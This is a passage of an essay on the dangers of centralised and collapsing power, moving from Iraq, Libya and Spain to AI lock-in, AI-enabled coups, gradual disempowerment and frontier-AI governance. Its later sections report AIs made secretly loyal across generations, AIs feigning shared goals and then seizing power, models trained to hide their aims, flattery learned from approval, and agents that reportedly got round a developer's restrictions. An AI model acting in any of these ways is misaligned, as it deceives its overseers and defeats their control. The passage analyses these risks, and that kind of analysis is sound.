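Reducing central power can also be dangerous if it happens through collapse. No collapse has yet caused an irrecoverable loss, but some have killed very large numbers of people.

In 2003, the American-led invasion of Iraq drove Saddam Hussein from power in about three weeks. In May, the occupation authority dissolved the army and barred senior members of the ruling Baath Party from public jobs. About 400,000 soldiers lost their jobs, and many kept their weapons. Insurgents and militias filled the power vacuum, and by 2006 Sunni and Shia groups were fighting a civil war.

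Estimates of the deaths differ by method. Iraq Body Count, which compiles media reports and official records, has documented about 120,000 civilian deaths from violence between 2003 and 2011, nearly half of them in 2006 and 2007. The Iraq Family Health Survey, by the Iraqi government and the World Health Organization, estimated 151,000 violent deaths by June 2006. Burnham and colleagues, in *The Lancet* (2006), estimated about 655,000 excess deaths by July 2006, but other researchers have strongly disputed their survey. Hagopian and colleagues, in *PLOS Medicine* (2013), estimated 405,000 excess deaths by mid-2011, with an uncertainty range of 48,000 to 751,000.

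By Iraq Body Count's figures, most of these civilians died after the regime had gone. Iraqis would not necessarily have been safe under Saddam, whose 1988 campaign against the Kurds killed 50,000 to 100,000 people, according to Human Rights Watch. But the regime was distinct from the state, and the occupiers could have removed Saddam without disbanding the army.

Libya had less of a state to preserve, because Muammar Gaddafi had kept the army and other institutions weak so that they couldn't threaten him. Rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed him in 2011. The new government first said that 30,000 people had died, but later confirmed about 4,700 deaths on the rebel side, with another 2,100 people missing. Daw and colleagues, in the *African Journal of Emergency Medicine* (2015), estimated about 21,500 deaths on all sides. The militias kept their weapons, rival governments fought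 a second civil war from 2014 to 2020, and fighters returning from Libya helped to start a rebellion in Mali.

Some of the damage came much later, in September 2023, when a storm burst two dams above the city of Derna and the flood killed at least 5,000 people. Engineers had known about cracks in the dams since 1998, but Gaddafi's government left them unrepaired for over a decade. A Turkish company had only just begun repairs when the uprising started, and the divided governments that followed never finished them.

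Keeping a dictator in power is not necessarily safer, as the war in Syria after 2011 showed.

In Spain, by contrast, the dictatorship's own parliament voted by 425 to 59 to replace itself with an elected one, a year after Francisco Franco died in November 1975. Voters approved the change in a referendum. The government legalised the Communist Party and held free elections in June 1977. Most judges, civil servants and police officers kept their jobs. An amnesty, which many Spaniards still resent, protected people who had committed crimes for the dictatorship. Political violence killed roughly 600 to 700 people during the transition, and an attempted military coup failed in 1981.

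Spain was richer than Iraq, no foreign army had invaded it, and many of Franco's officials wanted reform, so the method can't explain the whole difference in outcomes. Gaddafi showed little interest in negotiating his departure. Still, the comparison fits Geddes and colleagues' finding that dictatorships were much more likely to give way to democracy when they ended through elections or rule changes than when someone forced them out.

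### Sharing power without paralysis

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying people who share a resource without a central authority to manage it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common pasture than he could feed through the winter. Farmers around Valencia have settled disputes over irrigation water in their own weekly court for centuries.

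*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) lists the conditions that lasting arrangements for managing shared resources tended to meet. Everyone knows who may use the resource. The rules suit local conditions, and most users can help to change them. Users monitor one another, or the monitors answer to them. Penalties start small, and disputes are easy to settle. The government lets users organise themselves, and large systems are built up from smaller ones. Arrangements that failed to meet several of these conditions, such as those in some Turkish fisheries, collapsed.

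Her cases show that many overlapping bodies can prevent the kind of gradual harm in Bostrom's Type 2b, at least locally. But several of her conditions assume that people can survive the first offence. A small fine makes sense when someone grazes an extra cow on shared land, but it would come too late after someone had released a deadly disease.

Another solution is a federation, which centralises only some functions. Under the first constitution of the United States, Congress could not levy taxes, and amending the constitution required the consent of all thirteen states. In 1782 Rhode Island alone blocked a duty on imports, much as a single Polish deputy might have done. The constitution of 1787, which took effect once nine states had agreed to it, gave the federal government the power to tax and control of defence, foreign trade and the currency. It left most other matters to the states.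 This ended the deadlock without creating an absolute ruler, though it did not prevent the civil war of 1861.

An essay from the Cato Institute warns that such limits tend to weaken over time, especially in a crisis, and that central governments have gained power in the United States, Canada and Australia. A world government would be worse, since it would lack the exits and rivals on Bostrom's list. The essay illustrates the danger by supposing that a democratic world government has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Over a century, that gives a 63% risk of dictatorship. The essay puts the risk at 37%, which is actually the chance that the government stays democratic.

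The essay's preferred option is voluntary agreement between a few large powers, such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which greatly reduced the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer. The protocol worked partly because industry could replace the harmful chemicals and a little cheating did little damage. Countries have found it much harder to give up nuclear weapons, and an agreement among states would not by itself stop a lone individual with a home-made bomb.

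Caplan made a similar objection on Econlib in 2008, warning that uniting the world against threats to humanity might be more dangerous than the threats themselves. He feared that people would use exaggerated predictions of doom to justify a world government that then became totalitarian. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence before centralising power, but less persuasive if the threat turns out to be real.

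Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help despots survive and that a world government would be a single point of failure, so he does not judge whether its benefits outweigh its dangers. He suggests designing surveillance so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use it. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might keep frightened governments from building a more oppressive one in a crisis. But even a careful system might anger some people enough that they want the destruction it is meant to prevent.

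### Does the failure stay local, and can others repair it?

Whether to centralise control over a particular danger depends largely on what happens when one actor fails. Many independent actors are usually safer than one if the harm stays local and others can repair it. But if the harm spreads and nobody can repair it, every actor has to be reliable, which is harder to ensure with more actors.

| One actor's failure | Does it stay local? | Can others repair it? |
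|---|---|---|
| A village ruins its pasture | Mostly | Yes, they can send food and help restore it |
| A parliament paralyses itself | Not if its neighbours are predatory | Often, though Poland took 123 years to recover |
| A state starts a war | Not if alliances draw others in | They can rebuild cities but not replace the dead |
| A laboratory releases a disease that could kill billions | No | Perhaps not in time |
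| A world government becomes a dictatorship | No | There are no others |

The last two rows support opposite conclusions, so it helps to compare the risks. Suppose there are fifty laboratories, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of releasing a disease that would end civilisation for good. The total risk is about 0.5% a year. A world authority that cut each laboratory's risk tenfold would reduce the total to 0.05%. If the authority had a 0.1% chance per year of becoming a permanent dictatorship, the total would be about 0.15%, still well below the risk without an authority. If that chance were 1%, the total would be about 1.05%, about twice the risk without an authority.

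A body with narrower powers would probably be less likely to become a dictatorship. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine for it. An agency that inspected only those companies would have little control over anyone's daily life. But it would leave many other dangers unaddressed, and Bostrom warns that such limited measures might protect people only temporarily.

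## Could advanced AI remove the limits that ended centralised rule?

The danger of a world authority depends partly on how long a dictatorship could last with no rivals. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan asks whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or by accident. If it was their nature, he writes, totalitarianism probably isn't one of the great threats to humanity, but if it was an accident, later dictators could learn from their predecessors' mistakes and hold on to power indefinitely.

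He uses "totalitarian" to mean regimes that try to control nearly every area of life, such as Stalin's and Mao's. He accepts that ordinary authoritarian governments have often been durable.

### Caplan's dilemma

Caplan thinks these regimes' short lives were mostly an accident. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and it took foreign armies to remove him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while they were starving millions of people. Living conditions were comparatively good when the later reforms began, so Caplan doubts that economic failure forced them.

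Caplan thinks the new leaders made the difference. Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's system but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. As the veterans of the Stalin years aged, the party found it harder to choose a reliable leader, and in 1985 it appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. His moderate reforms grew into larger changes, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping won a brief power struggle after Mao's death in 1976 and began to introduce markets. Caplan points out that the Soviet leaders could have limited their choice to hardliners, and that Mao could have had Deng killed.

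He thinks new leaders softened mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. High officials saw this most clearly, since they had the most contact with foreigners. A regime can protect its future leaders from such doubts by closing its borders, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But then it can't adopt foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that a rival can overthrow it at little risk.

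A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and no rival could overtake it. It could safely stagnate, and Caplan thinks stagnation might even help, because officials would find it easier to avoid all change than to work out which changes were dangerous. A few totalitarian states that were always at war with one another, as in George Orwell's *1984*, might do nearly as well. Orwell thought having enemies would help each state keep its people fervent. Herb Kahler, a reader commenting on Caplan's summary of the argument at Econlib (2005), drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same idea. He argued that a would-be world dictator would have no foreign enemy to justify emergency powers.

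Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He also estimated how various developments would change that probability.

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
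| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

These figures imply that he thought the chance of all countries merging into one was at most 20%, since anything higher would push the total above 5%. He admits they are guesses, and on Econlib he told readers that anyone whom the chapter made afraid for their own future was taking him too seriously. But they show how much his argument depends on there being rival countries, since he thinks lasting totalitarianism is 250 times as likely under a single government as if the number of countries doesn't fall.

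A thousand years is also a demanding standard. At the average modern dictatorship's hazard rate of 4.9% a year, practically no regime would last that long. To have an even chance, a regime would need a rate of about 0.07% a year, which is about seventy times lower.

Caplan has little evidence, because there have been few totalitarian regimes and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. Hitler's defeat also looks less accidental than Caplan suggests. Hitler's generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, but nobody could overrule him, and Caplan himself says concentrated power let leaders' peculiarities decide the fates of millions. The Chinese Communist Party still governs China, so Deng's reforms ended a totalitarian government without ending centralised rule.

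Caplan's chapter mentions AI only in a footnote. Bostrom had suggested to him that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could let one country or bloc subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied that modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly for that to happen. Later writers have taken the possibility more seriously and asked how AI might weaken each limit on a ruler's power.

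### Rulers die

Caplan thought life extension could end the succession problem. If medicine could have kept Stalin and Mao in peak condition, he writes, they might well still be in power. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s copying his mind onto a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

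Ending old age would make little difference to most dictators, but it would add the most time to the rule of those who are already hardest to remove. Anders Sandberg has estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Suppose that old age gives every ruler a 2% chance of dying each year. A ruler who also has a 10% chance of being overthrown each year would last about 8 years on average, or 10 without ageing. A ruler with only a 1% chance of being overthrown each year would last about 33 years, or 100 without ageing.

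A ruler also doesn't need to live for ever if something else can carry out his wishes after he dies. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make this possible. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.

The founders of such an institution would first have to preserve their goals in enough detail to settle questions they never considered. A written constitution is too limited for this, but an AI could do it. The founders could spend years explaining to the AI how they wanted it to interpret their rules in unusual cases, and then save it. Whenever a dispute arose, the institution could start a fresh copy and ask it. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

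Next, the institution would have to protect the stored mind from damage. Computers can store several copies of the same data and use the version found in most of them. Suppose that each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted before the next check. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With five it is wrong about once in 100,000, and with eleven about once in 2 billion. Keeping the copies far apart also protects the data from fires and earthquakes. These methods are established engineering and don't require AGI.

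Keeping the AI loyal is harder. It has to learn about the world to be useful, and learning might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting working AIs to a version that has passed thorough tests, and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. The institution could also give many copies slightly different accounts of a difficult question and check whether they reach the same answer. If some argument reliably changed the AIs' goals, the institution could keep them from encountering it. An extremely cautious institution might stop all philosophy and all new technology.

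Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate unwanted drift in its goals, though they can't rule out every source of drift. They assume that someone will have solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Nobody has solved it yet. They claim that AGI would make such an institution feasible, though not that anyone will build one, and that it could last for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up.

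Nobody can copy a human mind onto a computer, and it isn't obvious that a dictator would gain from doing so. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves. Each copy of a person might want happiness for itself, so the copies could come into conflict. Stalin, for example, might have been in more danger from a Politburo of his own copies than from any he actually faced.

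### Outsiders compete

AI might end outside competition by letting one country get so far ahead that it could dominate the others, although it is uncertain how long such a lead would last. MacAskill thinks rivals could also reach a permanent settlement. Two states could build their armies and police forces around AIs that enforce the same treaty, and inspect each other's AIs to check that they do. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that several powers could survive side by side indefinitely. These could be dictatorships like those in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, but without the wars between them.

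Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. To protect itself from outside threats, it would have to stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, becoming a comparable power or leaving to start a rival civilisation in space. They argue that it would even have the resources for an AI to watch each person constantly, though they doubt that it would need to.

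In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain, or perhaps more, cost about $10 an hour. Running it all year to watch one person would have cost nearly $88,000, far more than the average person in the world produces in a year. But estimates of how fast the price of computing has historically fallen range from 6-fold to 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest of those rates, the annual cost would drop to about $2,400 after twenty years and $400 after thirty. The comparison with the brain is rough, and a computer would need more than processing power to monitor someone competently.

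The institution wouldn't need to be so secure at the start. It could first make itself safe for a few decades, and use those decades to make itself safe for a few centuries. Suppose that a regime begins with a hazard rate of 5% a year and halves it every twenty years. The total hazard over all future time is then

0.05 × 20 / ln 2 ≈ 1.44

where ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The chance that the regime never falls is exp(−1.44), or 24%. If the hazard rate stayed at 5%, that chance would be zero. A regime can therefore turn out to be permanent even though its hazard rate never quite reaches zero, a possibility that the earlier model excluded by keeping the rate constant.

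Much of this depends on the assumption of dominance. In a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as a weak point in his case that this may be the most important century in history. Competition is one reason to doubt lock-in. Even if rulers stopped dying of old age, rival societies could keep outgrowing, imitating or attacking one another, so none could safely stop changing. A world government might also break up, as many empires have.

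Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about a society that is willing to give up economic growth and new technology, because it would face fewer surprises. But no state could safely do that until it had defeated or absorbed its rivals. It would have to adapt faster than they did until then, and afterwards stop adapting without losing control. No state has ever had the chance to try this, so there is no historical evidence on whether it would work.

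### Rulers need soldiers and workers

Insiders removed most of the dictators in Svolik's data, because every dictator needs people who can turn against him. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could end this dependence. Robots could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and software could replace officials who might leak or delay a plan. After a coup, the new ruler could also replace the people who had helped him.

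Davidson and colleagues describe several ways AI might enable a coup. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AIs obey him, and the developers might never settle what the AIs should do if his orders were illegal. The head of an AI company might order his AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass that loyalty on until some of the AIs controlled weapons. A small group with exclusive access to the best AI might hack into the army's machines or secretly build an army of its own. Such a group wouldn't need to control every unit. They note that conventional coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions, when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

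Suppose a president needs ten military units to carry out an illegal order, and each unit's human commander has an independent 20% chance of refusing. All ten will obey only about 11% of the time. If copies of a single AI replace the commanders, and the copies all make the same decision, with a 20% chance of refusing, all ten units will obey 80% of the time. They will all refuse 20% of the time, compared with about one time in ten million under human commanders. Whether the developers decided that the AI should refuse illegal orders would therefore matter more than the conscience of any one general.

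The coups that Davidson and colleagues describe would require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. It would have to surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and in some scenarios it would also have to control robots that could fully replace soldiers. Nobody has carried out such a coup, but a few of the parts exist. Researchers have trained AI systems to hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them, although Davidson and colleagues considered this deception basic and easy to discover. AI surveillance already seems to help at least one autocracy. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protests.

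AI soldiers wouldn't necessarily make a ruler safer. If he could take power without human supporters, someone else could take it from him the same way, and the engineers who maintain his army might be well placed to try. Coups could become more frequent, with almost every one bringing in another centralised regime.

People could also lose their influence without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens largely because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of economic output for over a century. If AI took over most of the work, governments could raise most of their money from AI companies instead. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. These states need less from their citizens,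 so they can be less attentive to them.

Such a change could happen without anyone planning it. A state that kept people in jobs that AI could do better would fall behind its rivals, so every state would have a reason to replace those workers. Elections might continue, but ministers would rely on AI to draft new laws and explain existing ones. An AI-run police force might predict protests and stop them before they began.

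This is a problem for Caplan's defence of competition. He wants many governments partly because each has to treat its people well to keep them and their capital. But that protects people only while a government gains from keeping them. If AI produces nearly all the revenue, the government might be glad to see them leave, and other countries might not want them. Competition could then favour the states that spend least on their citizens.

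The comparison with oil states doesn't prove that democracy would fail. Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Laws and habits can outlast the needs that produced them, and voters could give themselves a share of AI profits while they still had the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to resist such measures, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process. Each step in their argument is plausible, but the argument is untested because no country yet gets most of its revenue from AI.

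The outcome they fear also doesn't have to be centralised in the usual sense. Many states, companies and AI systems might hold power and check one another. They would need one another's cooperation but not that of ordinary people, who could neither block their decisions nor escape them.

### Rulers are misinformed

AI could give rulers some of the information that frightened subordinates withhold. During China's famine, an AI with satellite pictures of the fields and sensors in the grain stores might have detected the shortage without asking local officials, and recalculated every quota within hours. An AI would have no career to protect, and its developers could test its behaviour in thousands of simulated situations, which is impossible with a human minister.

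But rulers don't always use the information they have. Caplan gives the example of Stalin, who dismissed overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. More warnings from a machine might not have helped.

AI could even make a ruler's ignorance worse, as Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022). AI learns from records of what people say and do, so where people hide their opinions, it learns from the ones they pretend to have. A ruler may trust its conclusions because they look objective, and policies based on them may produce new data that seem to confirm the mistake.

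The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this idea in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using data on censorship in China. He found that an AI censor was less accurate when more censorship and repression had come before it, because people had learned to hide what they thought. Adding data from freer societies made the censor more accurate. If this holds more widely, a dictatorship that ruled the whole world would lose this source of data along with its rivals, which is a new form of Caplan's dilemma. But an experiment on censorship can't show how well a much more advanced AI would advise a ruler.

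AI advisers could also withhold bad news from a ruler, as frightened human advisers do. Developers train many AI systems partly on users' approval, which can teach the systems to flatter. If a dictator punished developers whose AI gave him bad news, they would probably soon train it to tell him what he wanted to hear.

AI could help a ruler stay in power without protecting his subjects from his mistakes. Cameras and phone records are more useful for finding people who are plotting against him than for discovering that one of his laboratories is unsafe. Finding plotters makes him less likely to be overthrown. Learning about the laboratory lowers the risk of irrecoverable loss, but only if he is willing to hear that his own project is a mistake.

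### New ways to break

A regime that relied on AI would have some weaknesses that earlier regimes didn't. It would need data centres, which are hard to hide and use a lot of electricity, and advanced chips, which come from a few factories. If an enemy destroyed the data centres that ran a government's army, police and tax office, all three might stop at once, whereas a king's officials could still collect taxes after his palace burned down.

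Finnveden and colleagues suggest protecting against damage by spreading copies of everything around the world, with enough resources at each site to rebuild the rest. A world government could do this more easily than a new dictator with a few large data centres and hostile neighbours.

Copies protect a regime only against faults they don't share. The table repeats the calculation for majority voting, then adds a 1 in 1,000 chance that the same fault affects every copy.

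| Number of copies | Chance of a wrong majority, independent faults only | With a possible shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 770 |
| 11 | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

With eleven copies, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared fault, and adding a thousand more would not reduce it. Davidson and colleagues warn of a similar problem in armies. If one project's AIs designed most of a country's weapons in a hurry, they might reuse the same software, and a hacker who found a few flaws could take over most of the weapons. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need. They think some attacks might cause worldwide failure in a highly centralised world but not in a more decentralised one.

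A dictator would also have to worry about whom his AI really served. An AI with secret loyalties would threaten him as much as it would an elected government, and he would be in more danger if he had already dismissed everyone else who could protect him. If he bought all his AI from one company, he would depend on that company. Using several companies, so that each could check the others' work, would restore some of the division of power he had wanted to abolish.

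The company might not fully control the AI either. In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident and in statements later that year, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got round its restrictions more than once. Davidson and colleagues write that someone who staged a coup with AIs that only pretended to share his goals might succeed at first and then lose power to the AIs.

These weaknesses might shorten a ruler's time in office, but most of them offer little hope to his subjects. After an attack on the data centres, people might be able to build something less centralised, but a hacker, a disloyal engineer or a disobedient AI would probably keep the system of control and use it. If the AI itself took over, the ruler's fall could be the irrecoverable loss, the kind of dangerous collapse that *c* stands for in the earlier model. Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems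 are more likely than people to end up in charge if nobody solves the alignment problem and people continue to build more capable AI.

### Lasting influence without lock-in

Even if these doubts about permanent regimes are right, an early AI-based regime could still affect the distant future. MacAskill calls this persistent path-dependence. An event has this effect if it could easily have gone differently, if its results last for a large part of the time that civilisation survives, and if they predictably change how good the future is likely to be. This can happen without anything staying fixed. For example, suppose either the United States or China becomes dominant after someone develops AI far more capable than people. The winner's government might change many times, but the world could still be very different centuries later because of which country won.

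People have been unable to control the distant future because they die, can't choose their successors' values, and face disruption from new inventions and foreign rivals. MacAskill expects advanced AI to weaken all of these obstacles, perhaps within decades. Eventually there might be almost nothing left to invent. The usual objection is that any influence would still fade, as past influences nearly always have. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably for a while and then settles. But this example shows only that some systems settle, and the Earth's weather has been changing for billions of years with no sign of stopping.

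The strongest example may be the power to design new minds. Developers could choose what AI citizens want, and parents or governments might one day do the same for children. MacAskill points out that a dictator with such citizens wouldn't need spies or terror, because the citizens would sincerely support him. Caplan earlier described a milder version, in which drugs or genetic engineering make people docile, and noted that the resulting regime might be less violent than past ones.

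People with designed preferences could outlive the regime that designed them. Suppose such a regime fell after fifty years and held free elections as it left power. The voters might choose the policies the old ruler had wanted them to choose. The regime would look fragile if judged by its years in office, and *q* would be zero because no centralised successor followed, but its effects could last for centuries.

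People might also make such changes to themselves. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who alters his own mind so that no evidence could make him doubt, or a party loyalist who makes himself unable to support anyone else. Even without a dictator, social pressure could lead many people to make the opinions of their time permanent in their own minds.

MacAskill guesses that the range of how good or bad the future could be will narrow by about a third this century. He expects most of the narrowing to come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking power. These are personal judgements about unprecedented events.

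The same technology could protect people from dictators. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every change except those that come from sources its founders approve of, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It might guarantee basic rights and regular elections, and prevent anyone from abolishing either. Elected politicians would be unable to bribe or dismiss the AI that enforced these rules. But if the founders wrote flawed rules, or the AI interpreted them badly, voters might be unable to remove it.

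## Should control of advanced AI be centralised or decentralised?

If AI can remove the limits on a ruler's power, it matters a great deal who controls the AI. In late 2026 no single company or government controls it. A few American companies build the most capable models and keep overtaking one another.

### Who is ahead, and who gets access?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than fifty tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took first place and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

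The leading company changes less often than the leading model, because a company's new model often replaces its own earlier one in first place. Globaia, using Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of leading company since GPT-4, about one every four months. According to ProPakistani, Anthropic took first place in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, having last led in 2024.

Many of these leads are too small to mean much. ProPakistani put Fable 5 one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, but in another version of Epoch's table GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points. Epoch re-estimates old scores as it adds models and tests, and it counts any increase as a change of leader. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. Lee points out in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 was three points ahead on software engineering.

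By late October, Astra shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI released a successor to Astra eight days later.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the best closed models. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The gap in cybersecurity was larger, at six to seven months in October 2026.

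Fewer companies control AI hardware than AI models. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of AI computing capacity. So the companies competing for the lead in AI mostly depend on the same few suppliers.

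Almost anyone can rent a leading model cheaply, but its developer decides who may use its most dangerous abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers, Axios reported. In November it offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic sells a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology only to organisations it has verified, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) explains.

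### Why a seven-week lead might be enough

Short leads are weak evidence that no company could dominate the others in a future where AI does most of the work of developing better AI. Stead and Hobbs point out that a sudden speed-up inside one company or country could create a large gap or widen an existing one.

Between August 2025 and April 2026 the top score on Epoch's index rose at about 16 points a year, or about 2 points every seven weeks. Suppose the leading company's AI becomes good enough to speed up its research tenfold, and its closest rival reaches the same stage seven weeks later. In those seven weeks the leader gains about 21 points, which would have taken 70 weeks at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too and stays seven weeks behind, but at the new pace a seven-week gap is about 21 points instead of 2.

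The speed-up might be much smaller than that, since research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments take computing power and time. Nobody knows how large a gap would let one company dominate the rest, and scoring higher on tests doesn't by itself give a company military power.

Rivals can now rent the leader's best model and learn from it. A company that expected to win outright might stop selling its best models and use them only for its own research. The index would not show this, because it measures a lead from the day a company releases a model.

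Forethought thinks governments could stop a leading AI company from getting too far ahead by requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also make it sell rivals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of systems trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. These rules would have to be in force before the speed-up, since a company that already dominated everyone else could ignore them.

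### Four arrangements

The main proposals for controlling advanced AI fall into four groups. A single national or international project could develop it, or several rival developers could. Developers could release capable models for anyone to download. Or a central body could take control for a limited time and let outsiders inspect its work. The table compares these options by the chance of misuse, whether a failure would stay local, and whether people could later reverse the choice.

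| | Chance of misuse | Does a failure stay local? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | Few people could misuse it, but on the largest scale | No | Only while others have the means to resist |
| Several rival developers | More people to watch, and pressure to cut corners | Sometimes, if rivals can contain it | Mostly, until one gets far ahead |
| Wide release | Someone will almost certainly misuse it | Often, but not if the AI helps create a deadly disease | No, because nobody can recall the copies |
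| Central control with a time limit and inspection | Inspectors may catch it | No, if they miss it | Yes, if someone else can enforce the limit |

A government can centralise control of advanced AI by merging several developers into one project, or decentralise it by letting them publish their models. Both are hard to undo, because the government can't easily take power back from a project that has become stronger than it is, and it can't delete a published model from every computer that has a copy. This is a reason to delay both while people are unsure which arrangement is best. But delay is also risky if one developer is about to pull far ahead of the others.

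### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how merging Western AGI developers would affect racing, theft and the concentration of power.

A single project would have no Western competitor, so it could spend more time on safety. But competition can also encourage safety, because companies have reasons to look for flaws in one another's systems and to appear more responsible than their rivals. Regulation could prevent some of the worst corner-cutting.

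The effect on China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled the West's computing power, it might get far enough ahead to pause when AI became dangerous. China might respond by pooling its own, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection, but it would also be a more tempting target. Forethought suspects that centralising would do more to keep stolen models away from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would try harder.

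Power would be more concentrated under a single project. It would be closer to the government and have less reason to sell its best systems, and fewer outside experts would be able to notice if someone had secretly made the AI loyal to himself. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses that no one should be very confident about the answer.

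The paper's conclusion depends partly on its estimate that AI has a less than 10% chance of escaping human control. If each of five developers has an independent 2% chance of building an AI that nobody can control, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. A single project would be safer unless the lack of rivals to expose its mistakes made its own risk about five times as high. The more someone worries about this danger, the stronger the case for having few developers, as long as those few are careful.

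Merging the developers might also slow progress, since the project would be more bureaucratic and would try fewer ideas. People who want more time to make AI safe might see this as an advantage, but people who want the United States to stay ahead of China would not.

Some people think the question is pointless because the developers will merge anyway. Training costs keep rising, and eventually only one project might be able to afford them. Forethought replies that two projects can survive if total revenue is more than twice the cost of training. Governments can also work closely with several companies at once, as they do when they buy weapons.

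Forethought thinks how well governments design either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. For example, a central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then pass its models to private companies that adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several developers could compete, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Both designs centralise some functions and leave the rest to others, much as the American constitution of 1787 did.

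These safeguards would be less secure in a single project. A company with rivals has to sell good models to survive, while a monopoly sells them only because an official requires it to, and the official can reverse that decision. Forethought had seen no convincing plan to stop a central project from ignoring its restrictions once it was powerful enough.

Several governments could also run an AI project together, an option that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores. Such a project would be decentralised only if its members could block its decisions in practice. If all the data centres were in one country, the other members' votes might count only while that country chose to respect them.

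### Would secure power improve a ruler?

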